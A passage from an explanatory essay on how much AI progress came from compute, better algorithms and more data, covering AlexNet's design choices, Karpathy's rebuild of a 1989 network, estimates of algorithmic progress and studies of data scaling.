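10^(26/5) ≈ 160,000 times as much compute for the same money

This lies between Hinton's two estimates of how slow the computers had been.

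Schmidhuber's dates are good evidence that the revival's main components had already been invented. They are weaker evidence that the ideas were ready to use, because researchers also had to know which of many published ideas were worth combining. For example, the networks in the 2010 digit paper, which Schmidhuber co-wrote, still used an S-shaped non-linearity 41 years after Fukushima introduced ReLUs. Schmidhuber acknowledges that his history may look like a conflict of interest, since it prominently features his own team's work.

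### What each part of AlexNet contributed

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes the unusual features of AlexNet's design in order of importance, and puts ReLUs first. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, a four-layer network with ReLUs got its error rate on the training images down to 25% six times as fast as the same network with tanh, a common S-shaped function. The paper says that with the traditional functions, the team "would not have been able to experiment with such large neural networks".

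If the same ratio held for AlexNet, each training run would have taken at least a month instead of five or six days. At Schmidhuber's rate of improvement, hardware takes about four years to become six times cheaper, so ReLUs gave roughly the same speedup as waiting four years for better hardware. The team warned that the size of the effect varies between networks, but they consistently found ReLUs to be several times faster.

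The team measured how most of the other parts affected the error rate, and the table gives these effects in percentage points. The top-1 error is the share of test images for which the network's first guess was wrong.

| Part of AlexNet | Reduction in top-1 error | Reduction in top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Second GPU, which made room for a larger network | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Normalisation, which damps a neuron when related ones are very active | 1.4 | 1.2 |
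| Pooling (summarising small patches) with patches that overlap | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Averaging the predictions for ten crops of each test image | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Varying the colour and brightness of training images | Over 1 | Not given |
| Any one of the middle convolutional layers | About 2 | Not given |

On the contest data used for most of these tests, AlexNet's top-5 error was 8.7 points lower than the best published result. None of the measured parts comes close to accounting for that margin. Adding the second graphics card reduced this error no more than adding normalisation, a short formula. The comparison probably understates the card's value, because the one-GPU network had almost as many parameters as the full one.

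The table leaves out two methods that may have mattered more. AlexNet had 60 million parameters but was trained on only 1.2 million labelled images, so it could easily memorise them instead of learning anything general, a failure called overfitting. Each label picked one category out of 1,000, which conveys about 10 bits, so all the labels together supplied about 12 million bits, or one bit for every five parameters.

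One remedy for overfitting was to train on random crops of each photograph and their mirror images, which gave up to 2,048 versions of each. An ordinary processor prepared them while the GPUs worked on the previous batch, so this took no extra time. The team wrote that without these extra images, overfitting would have forced them to use much smaller networks.

The other remedy, dropout, switched off each neuron in two of the largest layers with a probability of one half for every training example. A neuron could no longer depend on particular other neurons, so it had to learn something useful in many different combinations. In effect, the program was training a huge number of overlapping networks that shared their weights. At test time it used all the neurons but halved their outputs, which approximates averaging the predictions of all those networks. Averaging separately trained networks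 was a well-known way to reduce errors, but each one took days to train. Dropout gave a similar benefit for about twice the training time of a single network.

The team said the network overfitted substantially without cropping or dropout, but gave no error rates for those cases. Their account still counts against the claim that the 1980s lacked only hardware and data. Even with two GPUs and ImageNet, they needed methods that made a very large network quick enough to train and kept it from memorising the training images.

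### Modern methods on a 1989 network

For a 2022 blog post called *Deep Neural Nets*, Karpathy rebuilt a network that LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten postcode digits, then looked for ways to improve it with what researchers had learned since. The network had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 images of 16 × 16 pixels. The original images have probably been lost, so he shrank digits from MNIST to the same size. His copy made 82 mistakes on 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 in the original paper.

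Training took three days on a Sun workstation in 1989 and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop, a speedup of roughly 3,000 times. But he found that training the original network for longer did not substantially improve its accuracy. He then added newer methods one at a time. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Version | Passes through the data | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
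| Reproduction of the 1989 network | 23 | 82 |
| Modern formula for measuring the error | 23 | 87 |
| A version of Adam to adjust the weights | 23 | 72 |
| Training images shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout, and ReLUs instead of tanh | 80 | 32 |

Newer methods removed about 60% of the mistakes without new data or a larger network. In 1989, they would have lengthened training from three days to almost twelve, which LeCun's team could have managed.

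More data helped less. With 50,000 training images and the 1989 methods, the network made 54 mistakes, and with the newer methods as well it made 24. The larger dataset also needed far more computing. Karpathy trained on it for 100 passes, so the network processed about 30 times as many images as in the original run:

(50,000 × 100) ÷ (7,291 × 23) ≈ 30

That would have taken about three months on the Sun workstation. Even if LeCun's team had had more labelled digits, they would have struggled to use them.

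Karpathy's experiment is evidence that better ideas could have brought progress earlier, but he had the advantage of hindsight. He knew which methods had succeeded over the next 33 years and could test each one in minutes, while a researcher in 1989 would have spent days on every attempt, including the failures. The problem was also small. After making the changes in the table, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements and concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to go further.

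ReLUs illustrate how the two kinds of obstacle were connected. When Karpathy replaced tanh with ReLUs in the original network and changed nothing else, he saw no substantial gain. A researcher who had read Fukushima's work and tried the same thing in 1989 would have had little reason to continue. AlexNet's creators measured training speed rather than errors on new images, so their results are not strictly comparable with Karpathy's, but together the results suggest that ReLUs are most valuable in larger networks. If so, researchers could not easily have recognised the value of ReLUs until they had computers that could train such networks. This supports Moravec's argument that faster machines help researchers find the right programs, as well as run them.

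### Could anyone have trained AlexNet in the 1990s?

The 1989 workstation was hopelessly slow for AlexNet. LeCun's network needed about 64,000 multiply-adds for each image and processed about 168,000 images in training. Counting 6 FLOP for each multiply-add, as before, gives:

64,000 × 6 × 168,000 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

Spread over three days, that is about 250,000 FLOP/s. At this speed, AlexNet's 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP would have taken roughly 60,000 years. Better programming could have helped, but the processor ran at 16.67 million cycles a second, according to Creative Strategies' *Robots That See, Part 1*, so even one FLOP per cycle would have meant about 900 years.

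The fastest supercomputer of 1997, at 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second, would have needed only about four days at full speed. But AlexNet's own graphics cards averaged about a third of their peak. If the supercomputer had averaged between 17% and 33%, training would have taken:

4.7 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (1.5 × 10¹² × 0.33) ≈ 950,000 seconds, or 11 days

4.7 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (1.5 × 10¹² × 0.17) ≈ 1.8 million seconds, or 21 days

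The real figure would probably have been higher, because this estimate ignores memory limits and the time processors spend waiting for data from each other. Cireşan and colleagues said such delays were why it was hard to train their networks on computer clusters. On the same assumptions, the supercomputer could have trained their best digit network, which needed only about 10¹⁶ FLOP, in less than a day.

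The calculation also assumes that the researchers already knew the right design. With tanh instead of ReLUs, training would have taken two to four months if the sixfold difference in training speed carried over. Finding the right design takes many runs, and a hundred runs of AlexNet's size would have occupied the world's fastest computer for three to six years. Its owners would have had to give up all its other work for a method that most researchers were abandoning, and there was no ImageNet to train on. The Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* describes neural networks, large datasets and GPUs as three developments that depended on one another.

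Even well-equipped researchers had to limit their experiments. In *Learning Curves* (1993), Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at Bell Laboratories, where LeCun also worked, complained that training on large databases was computationally demanding. They proposed predicting how well a program would do on a full database, to avoid "the costly procedure of training poor classifiers" on all of it. According to the AI company Hugging Face, testing one change to a leading network on 60,000 examples could take three weeks. At that rate, a researcher with one machine could test about 17 changes a year.

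In 1995 Larry Jackel and Vladimir Vapnik, who had both worked on the paper, made a bet about such networks, which Hinton described in his 2012 lecture. Jackel bet that by 2000 researchers would have a theory of why large networks trained with backpropagation worked so well on large datasets. Vapnik, the leading advocate of support vector machines, bet that nobody would be using such networks by 2005. Hinton said both were wrong, because the limitation had been practical rather than theoretical. The bet shows that even people who had seen these networks work did not agree that larger ones would be worth the expense.

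Hinton's list also omits software. LeCun has recalled that neural networks were hard to use in those years because researchers had to program backpropagation themselves in languages such as Fortran or C. His own team wrote a special program for the purpose. GPUs were also awkward to program before CUDA. Cireşan and colleagues explain that programmers had to express the calculation as a series of drawing operations.

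By 2012 far more compute existed than anyone was using for neural networks. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Distributed Training Interactive Simulator*, 16 million graphics cards of the type used for AlexNet could have completed a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, enough for a model as big as GPT-4. The estimate accounts for the time needed to move data between cards but relies on guesses about some of their specifications. The cards alone would have cost about $5 billion, and AlexNet was trained on two. Even with that hardware, researchers would have lacked the transformer, which was introduced in 2017.

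## How much progress came from better algorithms?

The transformer is one of many methods that researchers introduced after AlexNet. Estimates of algorithmic progress try to measure the combined effect of these methods by how much less training compute is needed each year to reach a fixed level of performance. For the deep learning era, the estimates range from less than a twofold reduction per year to about 20-fold. Growing compute contributed more to AI progress than better methods did if the low estimates are right, but less if the high ones are.

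### Two ways of measuring

The more direct method is to pick a level of performance, such as AlexNet's accuracy, and look for the training run that reached it with the least compute in each later year. This requires few assumptions, but it only works if someone has trained a small, efficient model to an old standard, and most researchers try to set new records instead.

The other method fits a formula to many systems that differ in date, size and performance. If two models used the same compute and the later one predicts text better, the formula attributes the difference to better algorithms. This method uses data from far more systems than the first, but its estimate will be wrong if the formula is wrong.

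Ho and colleagues describe a "time leap challenge" in which researchers swapped old and new programs and computers, as Hippke did for chess. The programs were SAT solvers, which work out whether a logical formula can be true. Solvers from 2019 running on 1999-era computers solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on 2019 computers. Two decades of better algorithms had therefore improved SAT solving about as much as two decades of better hardware. Karpathy ran a similar test in deep learning by rebuilding a 1989 network, but it covered only that one small network.

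### Matching AlexNet with less compute

Tom Brown and Danny Hernandez, who had co-written *AI and compute*, used the fixed-performance method in a 2020 analysis for OpenAI. They trained mostly open-source versions of later image-recognition networks and recorded how much compute each needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. This meant the compute needed had halved every 16 months, and Cotra started from that rate in her forecast.

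Hernandez and Brown found faster progress on other tasks, though over shorter periods. The table's last column shows each result as a yearly rate.

| Task | Fall in training compute | Period | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AlexNet at image recognition | 44-fold | 7 years | 1.7-fold |
| Beating an early neural translation system, English to French | 61-fold | 3 years | 3.9-fold |
| Matching AlphaGo Zero at Go | 8-fold | 1 year | 8-fold |
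| Beating OpenAI's first champion-level program at the video game Dota 2 | 5-fold | 3 months | 625-fold |

The Dota rate is unlikely to last a year. Hernandez and Brown suggested that some kinds of AI research advance in two stages, in which a system first needs a great deal of compute to gain a new ability and refined versions then need much less. Measured progress is therefore likely to be fastest soon after a breakthrough, and none of these rates can be generalized to AI as a whole.

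They concluded that algorithms had gained more than hardware, because Moore's law would have made the same training only 11 times cheaper over the period. But developers also spent more. Sevilla and colleagues found that the training compute of ordinary notable systems grew 4.3-fold a year after 2010. Compared with a 1.7-fold yearly gain from methods, compute's share on a logarithmic scale is:

log(4.3) ÷ (log(4.3) + log(1.7)) ≈ 73%

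Algorithms thus contributed more than cheaper chips did, but less than cheaper chips and larger budgets together.

The 44-fold figure measures how much less compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, so it also leaves out the compute saved by AlexNet's own methods, which were the most important advance of 2012. Hernandez and Brown thought that new abilities generally involve more conceptual progress than later savings do, since a breakthrough may reduce the compute required from "totally infeasible" to merely high.

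### Fitting a formula to many models

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu applied the statistical method to image recognition in *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (2022). According to Ho and colleagues, they found that every nine months, better algorithms halved the compute needed for the same performance, almost twice as fast as in Hernandez and Brown's analysis. Erdil and Besiroglu attributed 25–70% of the improvement to algorithms, 30–55% to compute and 10–30% to larger datasets.

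They divided the credit using Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages what each cause adds over every possible order of the causes. Suppose a network has an error rate of 20%. More compute alone would cut it to 12%, a better method alone would cut it to 16%, and both together would cut it to 10%. Compute removes eight percentage points if it comes first and six if it comes second, an average of seven. The method removes four or two, an average of three. Compute therefore gets 70% of the credit.

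Besiroglu and Erdil then worked with Anson Ho and others on language models. Ho and colleagues started from the Chinchilla formula, in which loss depends on the number of parameters N and training tokens D. They replaced both with effective amounts that grow exponentially with the publication year Y:

effective N = N × e^(g × (Y − Y₀))

effective D = D × e^(h × (Y − Y₀))

Here Y₀ is a reference year, and the fitted constants g and h are the rates at which better methods increase effective parameters and effective data. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

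The team collected more than 400 language models, of which 231 had enough published information to use. Researchers had tested them on Wikipedia articles or on Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. The team tried about 90 versions of the formula and chose the one that best predicted models left out of the fit. In that version, better methods alone doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The team also calculated that switching from Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size to Hoffmann and colleagues' cut the compute needed by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models. That equals at most about a year and a half of progress at the estimated rate.

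Between 2014 and 2023, the gain from methods comes to about 22,000-fold, while raw training compute grew a little over a million-fold, or about six orders of magnitude. On a logarithmic scale, compute's share is:

6 ÷ (6 + log₁₀(22,000)) = 6 ÷ (6 + 4.3) ≈ 58%

Ho and colleagues also concluded that compute had contributed more, but they used Shapley values to divide up the improvement in prediction. Compute accounted for 60–95% of it and algorithms for 5–40%, depending on which models they compared. The logarithmic figure is slightly below their range for compute. The two methods can give different results because the logarithmic one gives equal weight to every tenfold gain in effective compute, while the Shapley one depends on how much each cause lowered the loss.

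### Problems with the statistics

Some laboratories have better methods than others, but the formula assumes that on any given date they are all equally good. In an extreme case, Magic's training recipe matched a leading open-weight model with about a fiftieth of the compute. In 2025 the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that the formula's assumption could make the estimates much too high or much too low.

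Estimates of progress in methods could be too low if an analyst assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods. Suppose that one laboratory uses ten times as much compute as another and also has methods worth a factor of ten. Its model is as good as if it had used 100 times the compute. The analyst attributes the whole improvement to the tenfold difference in compute, and so credits each tenfold increase with twice its real effect. When methods later improve by a factor of 100, the analyst counts only a factor of ten. If laboratories with little compute instead make up for it with better methods, the analyst underestimates the effect of compute and overstates progress in methods.

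Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in an essay for Epoch AI and wrote that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than his team's estimate. If that refers to growth on a logarithmic scale, threefold progress a year would shrink to about 1.13-fold. Whitfill also found a bug in the team's code, though fixing it changed the numbers only slightly.

Better tuning can also make a new algorithm look like an improvement. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) retested several network designs that their inventors had presented as improvements on the LSTM, a 1990s design for processing sequences. They used an automated search to find good training settings for every design. With proper tuning, the standard LSTM beat the newer designs on Penn Treebank and on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text.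 Many of the claimed advances had come from comparing a carefully tuned new network with a poorly tuned old one.

Ho and colleagues used both of those collections. Their estimate can still hold despite this finding, because careful tuning lowers the loss without a larger final training run, and the formula correctly counts that as progress. But the 22,000-fold gain includes tuning as well as inventions. Tuning also takes compute, because it requires many training runs, and neither Ho and colleagues nor Hernandez and Brown counted compute spent on experiments. Some of what they measured as better methods therefore came from using more compute.

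The measured gain also varies with the test, even for the same pair of models. In Magic's comparison with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the new recipe's gain was 48-fold on private computer code and 127-fold on mathematical reasoning. Against Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, it was 47-fold on the code but only 15-fold on the mathematics. A single number for the gap between two recipes would leave out most of this variation.

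### From twofold to fiftyfold a year

Later estimates used broader measures of ability than text prediction, and most were higher. The table combines the earlier figures with those that Ho collected for Epoch AI, including estimates by Aaron Scher and by Whitfill with two co-authors. Ranges are 95% intervals unless otherwise stated.

| Estimate | Mainly covers | Progress per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
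| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Image recognition | 1.7-fold | Not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Image recognition | 2.5-fold | Not given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language, pretraining | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Language, mostly pretraining | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | Language, mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
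| Scher, 2025 | Language, mostly pretraining | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | Language, all training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The range for the 2024 study is wider than the one first published because the team recalculated it with newer data. Ho's own figure is a judgement rather than a calculation, and he joked about how arbitrary it might be.

The ranges are so wide mainly because data is scarce. An analyst needs to know a model's release date, training compute and ability, but developers often keep the compute secret. Tests of ability also soon stop distinguishing models, because the models get nearly everything right. With only a few models at each level of ability, a single pair can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that gain over a year gives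 a 5¹²-fold improvement in efficiency, or about 240 million-fold.

Hardly any developers report how much compute they spend on training after pretraining, so the estimates largely miss improvements there. This pushes the estimates down, which is why Ho's guess is higher than his 2024 estimate. Developers can also train models specifically to do well on popular tests, which pushes the estimates up. Ho thought this justified only slightly more scepticism, since models transfer some of what they learn to other tasks.

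He still considered progress of several-fold a year likely, because different approaches and particular cases point to it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, scores much higher than GPT-3 on the exam questions of MMLU after training with the same amount of compute. He calculated that this implies progress of two- to fivefold a year. But he found it hard to believe that algorithms alone had improved tenfold every year, because that would be a million-fold gain over the almost six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and their designs are not so different. He suspected that much of the gain came from better data and that some methods save more compute in larger training runs. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) also attributes much of the gain to data, based on small-scale experiments.

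Ho's range is too wide to settle whether compute or methods contributed more. If training compute for frontier models grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, compute's share of the combined growth, measured in logarithms, is 70% when methods improve twofold a year, 41% when they improve tenfold and 29% when they improve fiftyfold. The evidence therefore rules out the claim that compute accounted for nearly all the progress, but it is consistent with compute accounting for most of it or for less than a third.

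### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

A developer can avoid some of these problems by testing all its models on the same text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published such measurements in November for 13 models since GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and argued that developers should use loss to set shared safety standards. Each model was tested before any later training, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that the company had kept out of the training data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed model, according to Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

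For METR, Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR gives a range of roughly four to ten, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

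Steady growth in compute cannot produce such a break. Suppose that compute growing fivefold a year had caused all of the earlier decline. By the scaling laws, each further multiplication of compute lowers the loss by no more than the one before. To make the loss fall seven times as fast, compute would have to grow by at least:

5⁷ ≈ 78,000-fold a year

No developer could expand its training runs that quickly. Either methods and data began to improve much faster in 2026, or the earlier years were unusually slow.

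There is good reason to think they were slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from a dip for the larger GPT-4.5. This fits the suggestion by a commenter, gw, that OpenAI had been unable to scale up its pretraining and then caught up all at once. The commenter cites OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, who described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. GPT-6.2 Astra followed about five or six months later, which was long enough for a large training run of three or four months. Over the roughly three and a half years from GPT-4 to the unnamed model, the loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, around a quarter of the recent rate. On this reading, compute is still an important driver, but its effect arrived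 late and together with that of accumulated research.

AI systems that do AI research are another possible cause. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's study of Anthropic found AI had probably caused most of the roughly twofold speed-up there (interval 1.3 to 3). That study concerned a different company and measured abilities rather than loss. When Anthropic published its loss curve in December, METR judged that it too had steepened in 2026, but less clearly. According to Techkoll, METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. If AI systems doing research were the main cause at both companies, Anthropic's curve should also show a clear break, so the comparison favours the catch-up explanation. The comparison is rough, because the two companies measured loss on different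 text.

Part of the break may come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4o used a larger token vocabulary than GPT-4 and divided text differently, and that the chart may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden real progress and made the earlier years look flatter. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, though OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample is small. The sample is also all code, so a developer that put more code into its training data could lower this loss without improving the model equally at other tasks. Raschka expects some future gains to come from this sort of choice about training data.

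Neither Epoch AI's capabilities index nor METR's own index shows a matching break in early 2026. In a research note described by Techkoll, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, as reasoning models do. Better use of those tokens could have raised OpenAI's scores during the years when its models' loss barely changed.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tries to measure how much progress isn't reflected in pretraining loss. Reasoning models with downloadable weights improved over time even when their pretraining loss was the same, at about 52% of the rate of the best downloadable reasoning models (95% interval 35–75%). If the leading companies' models follow the same pattern, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, estimates based only on pretraining leave out about half of recent progress. That half also depends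 on compute, because developers get it through reinforcement learning and longer answers, which both use a great deal.

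## How much came from more and better data?

Most estimates of algorithmic progress include gains from better training data. Some researchers think these gains account for most of the estimated progress, and that data was also the decisive input to the deep learning revival. Versions of this argument predate the revival.

### Simple methods with more text

*Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) came out of an effort at Microsoft to improve a grammar checker. Before trying to invent a better learning method, Banko and Brill trained existing ones on much more text. The task was to choose between often confused words, such as "then" and "than". Training examples needed no hand labeling, because any well-edited text already contains the right answers. They collected a billion words, where other researchers had used a million or fewer for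 this task.

Banko and Brill tested four learning methods, and accuracy rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in training text, up to a billion words. In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, they found that the worst of five methods, trained on about 20 million words, beat the best one trained on a million. One method only counted which word had appeared most often between the same two neighbours. With ten million words, it beat every other method trained on one million.

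The choice of method still mattered. The counting program was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. Banko and Brill also examined a sample of the mistakes another program made after a billion words. More text might have fixed 57% of them, but in 42% the features that program used were not enough to determine the answer, however much text it had seen.

Most tasks also lack free labels. To simulate such a task, Banko and Brill trained ten classifiers on a million correctly labelled words, had them label more text, and kept only the cases where all ten agreed. Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2% before falling to 95.9% as they added more of this text. Training on a billion correctly labelled words gave 98.8%.

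Curran and Osborne, in *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates* (2002), replied that large collections call for better models. They checked whether the measured frequency of individual words stabilizes over a billion words of news. The word "tightness" appeared 2,652 times, but its estimated frequency remained unreliable because journalists went long stretches hardly using it and then used it heavily. A program that ignores context can't learn this pattern from more text. They measured word counts rather than performance on a task, but their result is consistent with the 42% of errors that more text could not fix.

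In 2009, when neural networks were still out of fashion, the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira turned such findings into general advice in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They observed that speech recognition and translation had succeeded before tasks that look easier, such as sorting documents by topic. They attributed this to the enormous number of examples people produce by transcribing and translating every day. They also suggested that many tasks have a threshold of sufficient data. For example, a program that removed unwanted objects from photographs and filled the gaps with pieces of other photographs did poorly with thousands of photographs to draw on, but well with millions.

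This evidence consists of success stories rather than controlled comparisons, and only some of the advice has held up. Halevy and colleagues recommended learning from unlabelled text, as GPT-3 later did. But they also told researchers to rely on counts of words and phrases, and warned that abstract representations are hard to learn and tend to lose information. Neural networks succeeded by learning such representations. Halevy and colleagues were right about the importance of data but largely wrong about the method that would use it, as Moravec was with compute.

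### Why Li built ImageNet

When Fei-Fei Li began ImageNet in 2007, most vision researchers were trying to improve their models and used small datasets. She had learned from an earlier, smaller collection that programs did better with more examples and more variety. According to Understanding AI, she was also struck by the vision scientist Irving Biederman's estimate that people recognise about 30,000 kinds of object. She wanted a dataset that covered the objects people commonly encounter, so she went through WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning, and kept about 22,000 nouns for countable things as categories.

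Few colleagues saw the point of Li's dataset. A mentor told her that she had taken the idea "way too far", and she won none of the federal grants she applied for. Her student Jia Deng recalled critics asking why anyone would attempt thousands of objects when programs could not recognise even one well. Li's laboratory nearly ran out of money paying three people to check each image. When she published the dataset in 2009, the conference organisers gave it a poster instead of a talk.

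ImageNet let researchers compare methods at a scale where large neural networks could outperform other methods. Li's contest had 1,000 categories, while an established European contest had 20. Banko and Brill had found that the best method for a small dataset may not be the best for a large one, and the same was probably true in vision. Starting with the weights of a network trained on ImageNet also gave researchers a head start on tasks with fewer labelled images, such as locating objects or estimating people's poses.

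But the images alone brought little progress. After two contests in which older methods had barely improved, Li began to wonder whether ImageNet was too much for most algorithms.

### A test with 300 million images

Vision datasets stopped growing after 2012. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* that researchers were still training on about a million ImageNet photographs, although their GPUs and networks had improved every year. A single AlexNet network had a top-5 error of 18.2%, compared with 6.1% for the 101-layer network that Sun and colleagues trained on the same photographs. Since the training data was the same, the improvement must have come from compute and methods.

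Sun and colleagues then tested what more data would add. Google had 300 million images that a program had labelled using information from web pages and users' behaviour. About 20% of the labels were wrong. The team trained the same kind of network first on these images and then on ImageNet, which lowered the top-5 error from 6.1% to 5.3%. On a standard test of locating objects, the best score rose from 34.3 to 37.4 out of 100.

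Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, so each doubling helped by about the same amount. The new dataset was 250 times as large as the ImageNet contest's, or about eight doublings, and each doubling removed about a tenth of a percentage point of ImageNet error. Larger networks gained more. In locating objects, a 152-layer network improved by 3 points and a 50-layer one by 1.87. An earlier study had found that 100 million images brought no further benefit, and Sun and colleagues thought this was mainly because its networks were small.

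The experiment did not isolate data from compute. Training took about two months on 50 GPUs, and the team ran out of time after four of the ten passes it had planned. Each training step used 32 images in both cases, so the numbers of steps show how much more work the larger dataset required:

36 million steps ÷ 5 million steps ≈ 7

The network trained on the large dataset used about seven times as much compute as the one trained on ImageNet alone. Training the ImageNet network for longer would probably not have closed the gap, because it had already seen every photograph more than 130 times. The result is good evidence that more data helps, but developers needed more compute to benefit from it.

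### Do breakthroughs follow datasets?

Edge's short essay *Datasets Over Algorithms* (2016) argues that a lack of datasets may have limited AI more than a lack of algorithms did. As evidence, it dates the main algorithm and the main dataset behind six well-known advances.

| Advance | Year | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level speech recognition | 1994 | 10 | 3 |
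| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess | 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google translates Arabic and Chinese | 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| Google's GoogLeNet nears human-level object recognition | 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program learns Atari games | 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | | 18 | 2.7 |

The contrast is striking, but it depends on the choice of cases. The essay draws them from the "most publicized" advances of thirty years, so every dataset in the table led to a success. A fair test would also count the large datasets that led to nothing.

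The dates of the algorithms are just as questionable. The essay describes five of the six systems as using a "variant" of the older algorithm, and dating the variants instead would shorten the gaps. For example, it traces GoogLeNet to the convolutional networks of 1989, which leaves out everything researchers had added since, including the methods that made AlexNet work.

Some of the datasets were bound to be recent, because any company would use the newest data it could get. Google trained its translator on web pages from the same year, and IBM updated Watson's documents the year before the quiz. The essay calls a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games Deep Blue's key dataset, although the machine won mainly through massive search and hand-written chess knowledge. DeepMind's Atari "dataset" was a set of games, and the program used compute to produce its own training data by playing them.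 The essay also gives no dates for hardware. Deep Blue used special-purpose chips, so a column for hardware would probably show short gaps too.

The essay suggested that existing algorithms and hardware might soon let machines pass school examinations or the Turing test, given the right training data. The language models that later came closest to doing so used the transformer, which appeared a year after the essay, and far more compute than any 2016 system.

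Face detection is a better example of missing data. Around 2001, three programs using different algorithms became about equally good at finding faces in pictures, and they needed little computing power. In HLF Foundation's *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore*, the vision researcher Alexei Efros attributes the breakthrough to training on pictures without faces as well as pictures with them. This is one expert's judgement, but the similar results from different algorithms make it more convincing than the table. Still, researchers had always had plenty of pictures without faces but had not thought to use them.

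### Is algorithmic progress really data progress?

In 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge applied the argument to language models. He proposed dividing AI progress into compute, algorithms and data, instead of treating everything except compute as "algorithmic". In his view, much of what analysts call algorithmic progress comes from better data, meaning data that more closely resembles the tasks people care about and test.

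Millidge's main example compares two models with downloadable weights, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's older Llama 2. He says they have almost the same design and training set-up, but Qwen3 performs far better because of its data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on vast numbers of artificial exercises in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Nobody tests models on obscure forum posts from 2008, which Llama 2 might recall better.

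The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate a single cause. Millidge notes that Qwen3's dataset was also bigger, and training on more text takes more compute. He presents his argument as a judgement from experience, not a measurement, and accepts that reinforcement learning brought important new methods.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) takes up the argument and attempts a rough breakdown, though its author admits to having no experience of training language models. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000. Seven years later, Karpathy's nanochat matched its score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. The essay suggests that this fall might break down as follows:

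6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (more efficient programs) × 8 (better data) = 600

By these guesses, data is the largest single factor, but it accounts for only a third of the total fall on a logarithmic scale. Even an author sympathetic to Millidge credits data with 45% of the gain that remains when hardware is excluded.

Gundlach and colleagues could trace only a small part of the estimated progress to particular algorithms at small scales. Data might account for the rest, but Fogelson, a co-author, has said the team does not claim that it must. Millidge proposed a more direct test: training old and new recipes on old and new data with the same compute.

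### Old and new recipes on old and new data

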